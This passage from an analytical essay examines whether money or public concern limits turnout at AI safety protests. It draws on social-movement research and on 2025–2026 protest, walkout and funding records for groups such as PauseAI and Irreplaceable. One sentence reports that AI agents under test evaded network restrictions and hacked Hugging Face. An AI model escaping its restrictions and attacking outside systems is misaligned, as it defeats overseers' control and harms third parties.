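If Open Philanthropy's staff had rated protest groups highly and only concern for Good Ventures' reputation had prevented funding, the staff could have referred the groups to other donors, as they did with right-of-center groups. There is no public sign that they did, which suggests that they weren't persuaded of the groups' value either, unless the critic is right that their judgement had adapted to the donor's.

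### Legal limits

American law restricts what foundations can do, but the law doesn't explain well why major funders declined to back protest groups. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, doesn't fund 501(c)(4) groups, and the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't seem to have funded any. Many employer matching programs and donor-advised funds can't give to them either. The former CAIP employee estimated that these restrictions make about 38 percent of American giving unavailable to 501(c)(4) groups.

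Those limits made fundraising harder for CAIP, a 501(c)(4), but they don't explain why funders would refuse PauseAI US, which could take charitable donations and spend them on organizers and rallies. If the law had been the main obstacle, protest groups organized as charities should have found money more easily than lobbying groups, but lobbying groups did much better at raising it.

### What the closure of the Center for AI Policy suggests

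CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It was an insider lobbying group whose staff met with congressional offices of both parties, so dislike of protests was not why it failed to raise funds. SFF had backed it more than once, but Open Philanthropy and most of the field's other institutional donors decided not to fund it. The former employee knew of no funder that had dismissed it without at least a shallow evaluation.

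CAIP's failure shows that the high bar applied to advocacy in general, and protest groups seem to have fared even worse. The former employee estimated, very roughly, that direct advocacy received 2.5 percent of AI safety money, or about $20 million of $800 million a year. The same percentage of the smaller philanthropic total for 2025, $430 million to $540 million, is $11 million to $14 million. Mobilizing groups spent at most about $1 million that year, so direct advocates had at least ten times as much. Part of the gap may exist because few protest groups asked for funding.

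Like PauseAI US, and unlike most of the surviving lobbying groups, CAIP spoke openly about catastrophe and asked for strong laws, including licenses for advanced AI. According to the former employee, its closure left no advocacy group focused on developing and promoting legislation that ambitious. Groups with more modest requests, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, built large teams. So funders may have been avoiding ambitious demands as much as protests.

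CAIP's hiring mistakes make it hard to judge whether funders opposed advocacy in general. Several people who knew the funding world told the former employee that CAIP's own shortcomings better explained its trouble, and the employee then gave those shortcomings more weight. ControlAI talks about extinction, wants binding regulation, and apparently has a much larger budget than PauseAI, so at least some donors were willing to fund a blunt message when professionals delivered it.

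### Changes by late 2026

The clearest change is FLI's grant to PauseAI US, announced in May 2026. Coefficient Giving greatly increased its grantmaking that year, but it doesn't seem to have announced a grant to a mobilizing group or a new policy on them. Its grantmaking staff had gained some political experience by then. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it decided not to fund CAIP, and seemed open to applications from anyone wanting to start an organization to train advocates. Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy expert in June 2025. Green-Lowe welcomed these steps but considered them too few and too late.

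PauseAI US changed as well. Elmore told Shapira that she had expected to spend much of her time protesting against AI companies directly, but that this had become less of a focus. Her group now concentrated on getting constituents to talk to their elected representatives, and she had moved from San Francisco to Washington to be closer to that work. Contacting legislators is still grassroots mobilization, but new money for PauseAI US might pay for more meetings in Congress without making its protests larger.

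## What research on other movements says about money and turnout

A donation to a protest group increases turnout through several steps. The group hires an organizer, who has time to invite far more people than a volunteer could after work. The organizer starts local groups, so that friends then invite each other. Some of the money makes attending easier, for instance by paying for buses, and some helps keep volunteers involved after their first march. The donation may not increase turnout if the group spends it on video or lobbying, or if the organizer invites people who would never have come.

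Social scientists have studied each of these steps in other movements, but they have rarely measured what a given sum buys. *Collective Action* (Klandermans 2015), an encyclopedia article on why people protest, noted that there was surprisingly little comparative information on movements' resources. The research can therefore help a donor work out where money might matter, but not how much it costs to bring out each marcher.

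### From sympathy to the street

In 1987 Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema published a study of a large Dutch demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles. They divided participation into four steps: people sympathize with the cause, organizers reach them, they decide they want to go, and they overcome whatever stands in the way. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74 percent of the people in their sample opposed the missiles and 4 percent demonstrated, or about one opponent in eighteen.

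Those who came had been in contact with the peace movement, knew other people who were going, and had no illness or work to keep them at home. They also thought the march would push the Dutch government to act against the nuclear arms race, though not that it would stop the missiles.

The steps multiply:

marchers = population × share who sympathize × share of sympathizers asked × share of those asked who want to go × share of those who then come

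In the Dutch case the first share was 74 percent, so the other three must multiply to about 5.4 percent. Suppose organizers reached 80 percent of the opponents, 17 percent of those wanted to go, and 40 percent of those went. The product would be the same if organizers reached only 20 percent of opponents, 67 percent of those wanted to go, and 40 percent of those went. These figures are invented, but they show that very different campaigns can produce the same turnout. Organizers still had 80 percent of opponents left to reach in the second example, compared with 20 percent in the first. A donor who knows only the first share and the final turnout therefore can't tell what to pay for.

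Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) likewise treat informing people, motivating them and helping them overcome obstacles as separate parts of an organizer's job. Money can easily pay for posters and advertisements to inform people and buses to get them to a protest. Motivation is harder to buy, partly because it depends on friends. In the Dutch study, friends, relatives and neighbors influenced who intended to march more than contact from a peace organization did.

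People drop out at the later steps even when the action is easy. Oegema and Klandermans also followed Dutch people who said they would sign a petition against the missiles. Several months later, 18.2 percent had changed their minds, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed, so about 70 percent of those who had intended to sign did. People who intend to march probably drop out at a higher rate, because a march takes up a day.

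### When more asking helps

Imagine two cities, each with a million adults, 400,000 of whom sympathize with a cause. In both, a march draws 320 people.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers asked | 8,000 (2%) | 320,000 (80%) |
| Of those asked, wanted to go | 800 (10%) | 800 (0.25%) |
| Of those, came | 320 (40%) | 320 (40%) |
| Extra marchers if organizers ask 8,000 more people | 320 | 8 |
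| Largest possible crowd if organizers ask everyone | 16,000 | 400 |

The response rate distinguishes the supply-side explanation from the demand-side one. In the first city, 4 percent of the people asked turned up, and one more organizer who could reach 8,000 people would double the crowd, which fits the supply-side explanation. In the second, where 0.1 percent turned up, the same organizer would add only eight people. That fits the demand-side explanation, and the group would do better to find a demand or a message that more people want to march for.

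The figures for the first city are optimistic because they assume that the next 8,000 people are as keen as the first, which usually won't be true. Klandermans notes that organizers tend to recruit first among people they know. If only 2 percent of the next 8,000 wanted to go, the extra organizer would add 64 marchers instead of 320.

Research on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania site of a nuclear accident in March 1979, gives some idea of how much a movement can gain from better outreach. Residents formed an organization to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the cleanup, and 13 percent of the locals who agreed with its goals took part in its activities. When researchers asked the other 87 percent why they hadn't, 26 percent said they didn't know the organization existed and 8 percent said nobody had invited them. Another 18 percent cited family or personal concerns, and 7 percent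 cited economic pressures.

So out of every 100 sympathizers, 13 took part and about 30 had not heard of the group or had not been invited. The organization had reached the other 70, and 13 of them, or nearly 19 percent, took part. If the 30 it missed had been reached and had responded at the same rate, between 18 and 19 of the 100 would have taken part. That increase of about two-fifths would be well worth paying for, but about four in five sympathizers would still have stayed home. The gain might have been smaller, since some people may have said they weren't invited as an excuse.

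### Resource mobilization theory

Until the 1970s most American sociologists explained protest by grievances. They thought movements appeared when people became more discontented and came to share a belief about the cause. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this, citing studies that had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement's grassroots, if the movement is well organized and has the resources of an established elite group. On this view, changes in money, labor and organization explain why movements grow and shrink.

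They separated a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it time or money. Much of an organization's work is turning adherents into constituents. One of their examples was the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly. The union federation AFL-CIO set up a lobbying group, which organized older people only after the bill was before Congress. Older people needed help with medical bills, but that need alone hadn't led them to organize.

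McCarthy and Zald were also answering the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that rational people won't work for a benefit they will receive anyway. A law against pollution, for example, also cleans the air for people who didn't campaign for it. Olson's solution was to offer rewards that only participants get, but critics pointed out that somebody has to pay for them, and raising that money from sympathizers runs into the same problem. A wealthy donor can avoid this problem by paying for the rewards. This is probably the best theoretical argument for philanthropic support of protest groups, and it applies unusually well to AI, since everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, whether or not they protested.

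McCarthy and Zald were less encouraging about the effects of large donations. They expected organizations to hire more professional staff as their income grew. They also expected groups that depend on gifts from distant sympathizers to involve few ordinary members in the work, because these groups don't need members to keep their income. They recruit members mostly for strategic purposes, such as having some affected people to show to legislators. A large grant could therefore turn a protest group into something closer to a lobbying office. PauseAI Global's spending plans fit this expectation, since much of the new money would go to communications and professional advocacy.

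The theory is a weak basis for predicting turnout. McCarthy and Zald called it partial, drew mostly on American organizations of the left, and illustrated their hypotheses with cases more often than they tested them. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a course reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes some of the hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful. The theory also can't rule out the demand-side explanation, that concern about AI is too weak to draw large crowds, because it assumes there is always enough discontent.

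### Grievances and political openings

The Three Mile Island accident, which led to the temporary evacuation of more than 150,000 people, suggests that discontent can change quickly. The same organizers with the same budget probably could not have found as many recruits a year earlier. Klandermans calls such an event a suddenly imposed grievance. He thinks people protest to change their circumstances, to act with a group they identify with, or to express their views, and that anger strengthens all three motives. He considers any approach that leaves out one of these factors fundamentally flawed.

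In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, a study of two West German protest campaigns, Gerhards and Rucht also started from a pool of potential participants. Whether such a pool exists depends on demographic and ideological conditions, which organizers can do little to change in the few months before a march.

Other critics stress political openings. In 1973 the political scientist Peter Eisinger began looking for features of American city governments that were associated with protest, such as their formal structure and responsiveness. People who care about an issue and have been invited to a protest may still stay home if they think the government won't listen. The size of the demand also matters. The *Micromobilization* chapter suggests that students would be easier to rally for more loan funding than for free college. By the same reasoning, a worldwide pause in AI development might draw fewer people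 than a particular bill with a vote coming up, even among those who would prefer the pause. More organizers or more concern about AI would not directly fix that.

These disagreements are partly about which question to answer. If a movement's crowds change a lot within a few months while its staff stays the same, events are the more likely cause. But when two towns have the same complaint and only one of them marches, the more likely cause is organization, which is the only one of the two that a donor can influence.

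### Paying students to march in Hong Kong

Without an experiment, it is hard to tell whether people invited to a march would have gone anyway. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues ran a randomized experiment for *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021). They surveyed undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the city's annual July 1 march for democratic rights, which drew around 50,000 people in both 2017 and 2018. The results cover the 849 students with complete data.

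The researchers offered about 45 percent of the students, chosen at random, HK$350 (about $45) for five minutes' work at the 2017 march, collecting information to help estimate the size of the crowd. To attract students who might protest anyway, they paid for the information and not for marching. They made another 20 percent a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations a week later, to check whether the money itself changed people's behavior. The remaining 35 percent got no offer. The researchers also varied the share of participating students in each course and year who received the protest offer: none, about 1 percent, half, or three-quarters.

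The offer raised turnout in 2017 from roughly 1 percent to 11 percent. A year later, when no money was offered, 2.5 percent of the students who had not received the 2017 offer marched. Turnout was about 5 percentage points higher among those who had received it. Close to half of the students who marched in 2017 only because of the offer marched again in 2018.

The lasting effect depended on what share of a student's classmates were also offered money. In 2017 the offer worked equally well whatever the share. In 2018 it made a difference only where at least half of the participating students in a course and year had received it. The estimated effect was about 3 points where half had received the offer and 8 points where three-quarters had. Where hardly anyone else had, the estimate was slightly negative, though that may be chance.

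Bursztyn and colleagues think friendship explains this. Students with the offer in the heavily treated groups reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, and those among them who planned to march in 2018 were the most likely to do so. The researchers found no convincing evidence that changes in political beliefs produced the lasting effect. But only about 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018. The 98 groups had about nine students each in the final sample, so even a heavily treated group probably sent only about one student to the first march. Friendships formed at the march itself therefore seem unlikely to explain much, although talking about the offer afterward might have brought people together.

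The first result can support either explanation. A small payment raised turnout roughly tenfold, at about $50 in payments per additional marcher. Yet almost nine in ten of the students turned down $45 for five minutes' work at a legal, peaceful march in their own city. A protest group couldn't copy the method anyway, because paying marchers would confirm accusations that the movement is manufactured.

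The second result, which is more useful to organizers, is that getting one person to one event had little lasting value unless that person's social circle was involved too. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that anyone who wants long-term commitment from people should work through social groups. Hahrie Han's comparison of civic associations suggests the same, though it is less conclusive about cause because some chapters may have started with more motivated people. Donors can fund the coaching and relationship-building she describes.

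In an earlier Hong Kong experiment by some of the same researchers, students who came to expect a larger turnout across the university and the city became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed. Klandermans, by contrast, argues that expectations fulfil themselves, because people who expect a small crowd stay home. The experiment suggests that the common tactic of telling strangers a protest will be huge may not raise turnout, although hearing that a friend is going usually helps.

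### Whether money comes before or after protest

Well-funded movements often have large protests, but the protests may have attracted the funding. McCarthy and Zald describe how groups of poor people, such as the Massachusetts Welfare Rights Organization, used protest to draw attention and resources from wealthier sympathizers who had nothing to gain personally.

The civil rights movement is the most important case. Before 1955, national organizations such as the NAACP couldn't produce widespread protest because they lacked a mass base in Black communities. The Montgomery bus boycott succeeded because local clergy used their churches to support it. Church finance committees collected money, and regular services became mass meetings where people joined committees and heard news that local radio and television wouldn't broadcast. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert concluded in a 1986 article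 that foundation grants to the movement largely followed the protests and favored professional organizations.

This history counts against the simple explanation that philanthropic funding determines how large a protest can get, but it doesn't show that resources were unimportant. Congregations in Montgomery had spent decades paying for buildings, respected leaders, weekly meetings and a way to collect money, so the movement there didn't need a foundation to provide them. A movement without such institutions may need outside money earlier, and we can't tell from the civil rights record how well that would work.

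Research on other movements does show that organizations benefit from being ready before public support rises. The NAACP already had a system for raising money by mail when support for civil rights surged in the 1960s. McCarthy and Zald compare older organizations like it to firms already in a market when demand rises. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) had a staff member who knew the same techniques but needed time to persuade its leaders to use them. Da Rui and Fournes make the same argument for PauseAI, saying that a movement has to exist before a dramatic event creates an opportunity.

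Donors to past movements have tended to wait for large crowds before giving, which is one reason to distrust crowd size as a test of a group's merit. If AI protest groups fit this pattern too, small protests would explain part of the shortage of grants, so the whole shortage can't be counted as a cause of them.

### Which findings apply to AI

Social Change Lab concluded in 2025 that AI safety advocacy was mostly focused on insiders. This fits the step model, since advocates who hardly talk to the public don't ask most sympathizers to take part. But the finding can't show how many people would have come to protests if advocates had taken a different approach.

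Many people who already worry about AI are students or software workers, which gives AI groups an advantage in turnout. McCarthy and Zald pointed out that students and professionals can travel to a demonstration more easily than wage workers because they control their own time. They thought this difference partly explained poor turnout at a march supporting the Vietnam War. Only 22 percent of the volunteers who went to Mississippi for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers on vacation. Two percent were parents. Buses and childcare are therefore probably not the best use of an AI group's small budget.

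The lack of existing networks is a larger problem. AI safety has nothing like the Black churches, and the Hong Kong march had been an annual event for years before researchers ran an experiment on it. Klandermans writes that a movement can borrow a network from unions, churches or parties, or build its own. Borrowing is quicker but gives less reliable results, and the partner may use the campaign for its own ends. Irreplaceable is borrowing its partners' networks, while PauseAI has been building chapters.

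Klandermans adds that once a network has enough activists to maintain it, each additional one contributes much less. AI protest groups had so few paid staff in 2025 that this limit probably didn't affect them. Money for organizers would probably have let them ask many more people to come. How many would have come depends on how concerned the public was about AI, and the protests over the Dutch missiles and Three Mile Island are poor guides to that. Both threats were in a known place near the people protesting, while human extinction caused by future software has no location and is harder to picture. A march about jobs or a nearby data center might be more comparable to those protests.

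The Hong Kong result is also relevant to how to spread the money. Irreplaceable's organizers each cover about a dozen campuses, which is a sensible way to get many walkouts on one day. But if lasting participation requires recruiting whole circles of friends, the same organizers might bring out more marchers the following year by working on two or three campuses each.

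## AI protest turnout in 2025 and 2026 as a test of the supply-side explanation

If the supply-side explanation is right, crowds should grow when groups hire organizers or find partners, even if public concern doesn't change, whereas the demand-side explanation implies that they should jump after alarming news, even if budgets don't change. The London protests help test both explanations because the two kinds of change happened at different times. PauseAI's British chapter gained a deputy director and a partner organization before its February 2026 march, and the most alarming news about AI came several months after the march.

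These predictions are only approximate. When people become more worried, each invitation produces more marchers, so turnout could grow somewhat after bad news even if the supply-side explanation is right. A tenfold jump with no extra organizing would be much harder to reconcile with that explanation.

### London up to February 2026

PauseAI UK says London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. In May 2024, about 20 people protested there outside the government's technology department, as part of a PauseAI protest in 14 cities, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A reader of *One Year of PauseAI UK* found in the chapter's figures about the same turnout in November 2023, an unusually small protest in February 2025, and about 75 people outside Google DeepMind in June 2025. The February 2026 march drew about 300.

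PauseAI UK summed this up as attendance doubling roughly every seven months, but that figure depends on some very uncertain counts. The reader put attendance at the June 2025 protest at 75 in one place and seemingly at 40 in another. For February 2026, PauseAI UK wrote that its supporters and Pull the Plug's came in equal numbers, which would make PauseAI's share about 150.

| June 2025 | February 2026 | Implied doubling time |
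|---|---|---|
| 75 | 150 (PauseAI's share) | 8 months |
| 40 | 150 (PauseAI's share) | about 4 months |
| 75 | 300 (everyone) | 4 months |
| 40 | 300 (everyone) | under 3 months |

Joseph Miller, the chapter's director, accepted most of the reader's criticism. He hadn't meant seven months as a precise figure, and he thought 150 was a bit low because many people had come for both groups. He also said the crowd had been too spread out to see all at once, so even the figure of 300 was highly uncertain.

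Many of the protesters outside DeepMind in June 2025 may also have come from outside London. PauseAI held a conference in London that month for about 60 volunteers from around the world, and PauseAI UK has used conferences to raise turnout at protests. If many of the protesters had traveled for the conference, the number of Londoners willing to turn up grew even faster than the table suggests.

More organizing probably explains much of the growth up to February. Da Rui had joined as deputy director, and several volunteers had taken on larger jobs or started local groups. Pull the Plug brought in new people, some from climate activism. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centers around Britain that weekend, also supported the march.

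That week's news seems to have mattered less. Headlines were full of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Transformer's reporter expected it to come up in every conversation, but the marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following it. The organizers had reached people who didn't keep up with AI news but worried about data centers, water use and companies taking artists' work.

The small protest of February 2025 comes closest to an experiment. Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into other protests, and that attendance is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". A drop in public concern about AI presumably doesn't explain the low turnout, since concern would have had to collapse that month and recover by June. But this is one protest, explained afterwards by its organizer, and organizers may also work harder on events they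 expect to go well.

Another weakness of the supply-side explanation is that it counts Pull the Plug, a new partner, as extra organizing, even though the group existed only because its founders and members had become worried about AI. Concern may also have risen gradually in Britain between the two protests without any one story causing it.

### San Francisco in March 2026

San Francisco had more AI news and a longer tradition of protest than almost anywhere, but its crowds were no bigger. In early March, during the same Pentagon dispute, people protested against military AI and surveillance at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described them as "a small throng". Later that month, the group Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office and drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer described them as mostly men and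 nearly all white, carrying signs that most passers-by would not have understood.

These protests count somewhat against the idea that news alone produces large protests. But the story may have alarmed too few people, since few would see a dispute between a company and the military as a personal threat. Nobody has published what either protest cost to organize, so a small budget could explain the small crowds equally well.

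### Sign-ups after the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their network restrictions and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

The Guardian reported in early October that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, reprinted the article, and a Croatian report, srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, credits the same figures to the Guardian.

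Doubling to 100 applications a week after the hack implies about 50 a week before it, which fits the roughly 200 a month that da Rui and Fournes reported in their June appeal. Applications in Coxon's week therefore came in at nearly 14 times the earlier rate. PauseAI Global's resources can't have grown nearly that much over the summer, since in June it had only enough money to last until October. This jump in applications is the best evidence in the record for the demand-side explanation.

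The 681 sign-ups are less impressive than they look, for several reasons. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so the new volunteers were probably scattered. It also organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have produced some of the sign-ups. The Guardian article also reported a fourfold rise across August and September, which is probably a better guide to the lasting change than the best week. Signing up also takes far less effort than attending a protest. In June 2025, more than 100 people signed up for the DeepMind protest, and at most about 75 came.

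A group can also have too few organizers to handle a surge like this. In spring 2026 Miller said PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. If a fifth of the 681 lived in Britain, that single week would have brought the chapter about 136 people, more than all its reliable volunteers. A half-hour call with each of the 681 would take 340 hours, about two months of full-time work for one organizer. People who don't get a call may well lose interest, and a low turnout later would then look like weak demand.

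Miller told the Guardian that handing out leaflets outside Brixton station in south London was the easiest it had ever been, because somebody came over to talk every few minutes. The response rate had risen, so an hour of organizing brought in more people than before. Many of those he met worried about schools and sloppy office work, and he heard about AI "killing everyone" more from young people.

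Other groups grew without help from the AI safety movement. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land, told the Guardian its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centers in Scotland. The charity was already organized, and the data centers gave people a local grievance, what Fournes called a "very physical, concrete object of protest".

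### The London march of November 2026

PauseAI UK held its next big march on November 21, 2026, from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* both reported "hundreds" of people. The articles are so alike that they probably come from one news agency dispatch, and the second therefore doesn't confirm the first.

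A November turnout of "hundreds" is too vague to test much. If the February crowd of 300 had doubled every seven months, about 720 people would have come. The same growth from PauseAI's own 150 gives about 360, and the chapter had aimed for at least 600, twice the February crowd. "Hundreds" fits all three numbers. However, both reports said that more than 300 people had marched in February, and neither described November's march as bigger. A reporter would probably have mentioned a large increase.

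PauseAI UK was the only organizer that either report named. A crowd of 300 would therefore mean that the chapter doubled its following in nine months, during which it lost its regular funding from PauseAI Global and announced no large new grant. That would support the demand explanation. But the chapter also had more of Miller's time, since he had suspended his doctorate to run it, and Fournes said many volunteers had suddenly begun giving much more time. These people responded to the news by becoming organizers, so their work fits both explanations.

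The November crowd seems to have been different from February's, when marchers brought a wide mix of complaints. All three marchers quoted by Yeni Şafak talked about extinction or losing control of AI, though three people chosen by a reporter may not represent the crowd. If they were typical, November is a better measure than February of how many Londoners will march against the risks that AI safety groups care about. Turnout was still in the hundreds, about two months after the biggest surge of alarm those groups had seen.

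### Paid organizers and the October walkouts

Irreplaceable's campus walkouts were a more deliberate test, because the group hired organizers and set a target beforehand. Its job advertisement, *Distributed Organizer*, offered a six-to-eight-week contract. The organizers would coach student leaders at a dozen or so flagship campuses and help other campuses that signed up on their own. The target was walkouts at more than 100 colleges in the week of October 20.

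About half that many places took part. On the eve of the walkout, Irreplaceable expected students from more than 50 campuses to join, according to Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24, later reported protests in more than 50 cities. TGcom24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico* reported protests in 31 states with "thousands" of participants.

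The number of campuses could be higher if some walked out on other days that week, or lower because some of the locations weren't campuses. The Denver rally, for example, took place outside the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

Nobody has published a national headcount. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 5,000 people in 50 places, the average was 40 to 100 per place. Local reports are consistent with modest numbers. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported that "some students" walked out at Northeastern University. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) reported that a few dozen students marched at San Diego State University on the same day to end the university's OpenAI contract, but it didn't link them to Irreplaceable.

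The organizers cost little for the turnout they achieved. At the $2,000 a week that Protos reported, a contract of six to eight weeks costs $12,000 to $16,000, or $1,000 to $1,300 for each of a dozen campuses. If only half of an organizer's campuses walked out, the pay came to $2,000 to $2,700 per walkout, or $20 to $67 per person with 40 to 100 people at each. The Hong Kong experiment paid about $50 for each additional marcher. Irreplaceable's cost for each additional person is higher than the $20 to $67 average, because some students would have protested anyway and partner groups also put in work. Its page eventually listed 22 partners, including Women's March and Public Citizen.

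Irreplaceable still reached more than 50 locations within eight weeks of launching, compared with 14 cities worldwide for PauseAI's 2024 protest. This fits the supply-side explanation well, but Coxon gave his warning within about two weeks of Irreplaceable's launch. The group hired organizers just as students were becoming easier to recruit, and nobody can separate the two effects.

Students joined the walkouts for many reasons besides AI safety. At Florida A&M University the organizers, who belonged to Dream Defenders, focused on surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. One student there also mentioned job applicants whom AI had rejected. At the Colorado School of Mines, the student who led the walkout talked about the climate, jobs for programmers and classmates cheating with AI. In Boston the president of the state teachers' association called for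 "educators, not ed-tech". Funding organizers may have shown how many people will protest against AI in general, which is probably more than would protest against the risk of extinction.

### What students did without paid organizers

In November 2026 nearly 200 students walked out of an arts high school in New Haven, Connecticut. According to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026), the protest began after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel. Gabriel was upset and contacted a fellow student, Ash Emka, and the two planned a petition and then the walkout.

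The New Haven student protest drew more people than the likely average at Irreplaceable's locations and about as many as the highest estimate for the San Francisco rally, with no mention of paid organizers. The students had a grievance at their own school, which supports the demand-side view that motivation matters most. Being at a school also meant they could all hear about the protest from each other within hours. Paid organizers spend most of their time creating that kind of contact among strangers, so New Haven also shows how much turnout depends on people hearing about a protest from someone they know.

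More than 1,000 students walked out on four campuses in Washington, DC, to protest the National Guard's presence in the city, according to *Sunrise Hubs organize the largest student walkouts of Trump Presidency*, published by Sunrise Movement, one of Irreplaceable's partners. That is an average of over 250 per campus, at least two and a half times the likely average for the AI walkouts. This suggests that the same kind of network brings out more students when they are protesting soldiers in their own city. But Sunrise was describing its biggest success, and it concentrated on one city.

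In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face hack, Sunrise and two other groups trained students in Washington to organize against technology companies. Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) reported that more than 30 of them then occupied OpenAI's lobbying office and that police arrested 13. The students talked about jobs, drinking water and political money. Thirty is a normal size for a sit-in that risks arrest, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many students would have joined a legal march.

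### A march that depends on 100,000 pledges

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has asked people to pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people sign up. The threshold removes one reason for staying home, the risk of traveling across the country to join a crowd of 50.

The pledge would also remove some of the uncertainty about demand, but only if many people signed. If 100,000 did, weak concern would clearly not be the main limit on protest size, because even one in ten turning up would make a march of 10,000, more than thirty times the London crowd of February 2026. If the total stayed far below 100,000, the cause could be weak concern, or it could be that most sympathizers had never heard of the pledge, which needs organizers to spread it just as a protest does. A high threshold may also discourage people who expect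 it never to be met.

### Agreement and priority in the polls

Many more people support slowing AI than treat it as urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz collected poll results in his newsletter, thezvi, around the start of October 2026. In one national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that 80 percent expected widespread job losses within ten years.

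Shor also found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Mowshowitz doubted that hostility to AI would look as strong after adjusting for how much people cared.

This is what the demand-side explanation predicts, and it weakens De Simone's claim that a pause is already popular and groups only need to turn that support into action. A pause is popular, but a group can't mobilize people around a concern they rarely feel.

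However, large protests could still be possible with a middling rank, because rankings average over all voters and a protest needs only a small, committed minority. The 300 people who marched in London in February were about one Londoner in 30,000. If one in 1,000 cared enough to march and organizers reached all of them, the crowd would be about 9,000, and AI could still rank 22nd among everyone else. The polls are American and the march was British, but the arithmetic would be similar in an American city.

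The polls can help explain when protests grow. If agreement was already high before the summer of 2026, as De Simone thought, it can't explain September's surge in sign-ups. The priority people gave the issue did change that quickly, so it is the better measure of demand. Testing whether turnout rises and falls with priority would require weekly polls.

### Why the timing does not settle the cause

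On timing alone, London's growth up to February 2026 fits the supply-side explanation better, while the September sign-ups fit the demand-side one better. The November march might have shown which explanation is right, but it lacks a proper count. A crowd of 250 would suggest that the alarm had faded or that organizers had failed to use it, while a crowd of 900 would be hard to explain without rising concern. The San Francisco estimate is even rougher, with an upper end several times its lower end.

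Funding also grew as the news about AI got worse. PauseAI Global hired staff from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced its grant to PauseAI US in May 2026, and Irreplaceable launched between the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. PauseAI UK is a partial exception because it lost its main source of funding before the news got worse. But no British group kept its organizing steady through the autumn, so PauseAI UK has no comparison group. The London record also includes only about six large protests, which differed in partners, targets and demands.

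Even smooth growth would not show that organizers caused it. PauseAI UK expects AI progress itself to be the main driver of its growth. It assumes that the amount of evidence people need before becoming concerned follows a bell curve, and expects more people to become concerned as AI improves. If willingness to march followed the same kind of curve, a turnout of one person in 30,000 would put the cutoff for marching about four standard deviations from the average, where the curve is very thin. If better AI then moved the cutoff half a standard deviation closer to the average, about seven times as many people would march, and a crowd of 300 would become more than 2,000 with no change in organizing. Crowds could keep multiplying this way for years, and a group that had merely existed throughout would appear to have caused the growth.

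PauseAI UK doesn't think that would happen unaided, because concern alone doesn't produce coordinated action. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20 percent with the chapter's current staff and funding, and 50 percent with ten staff. These are guesses from someone seeking donations, but they do show that the person closest to the London protests thinks both limits matter, since he expects only an even chance of success with a much larger staff.

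Larger protests may also attract funding, as they seem to have done in the civil rights movement. PauseAI UK published its doubling claim in a post that asked for donations, so donors who responded to it were giving partly because the protests had grown. Pull the Plug, which had about 300 members by October 2026, has an anonymous backer from the AI industry who may also have chosen it because it was attracting people.
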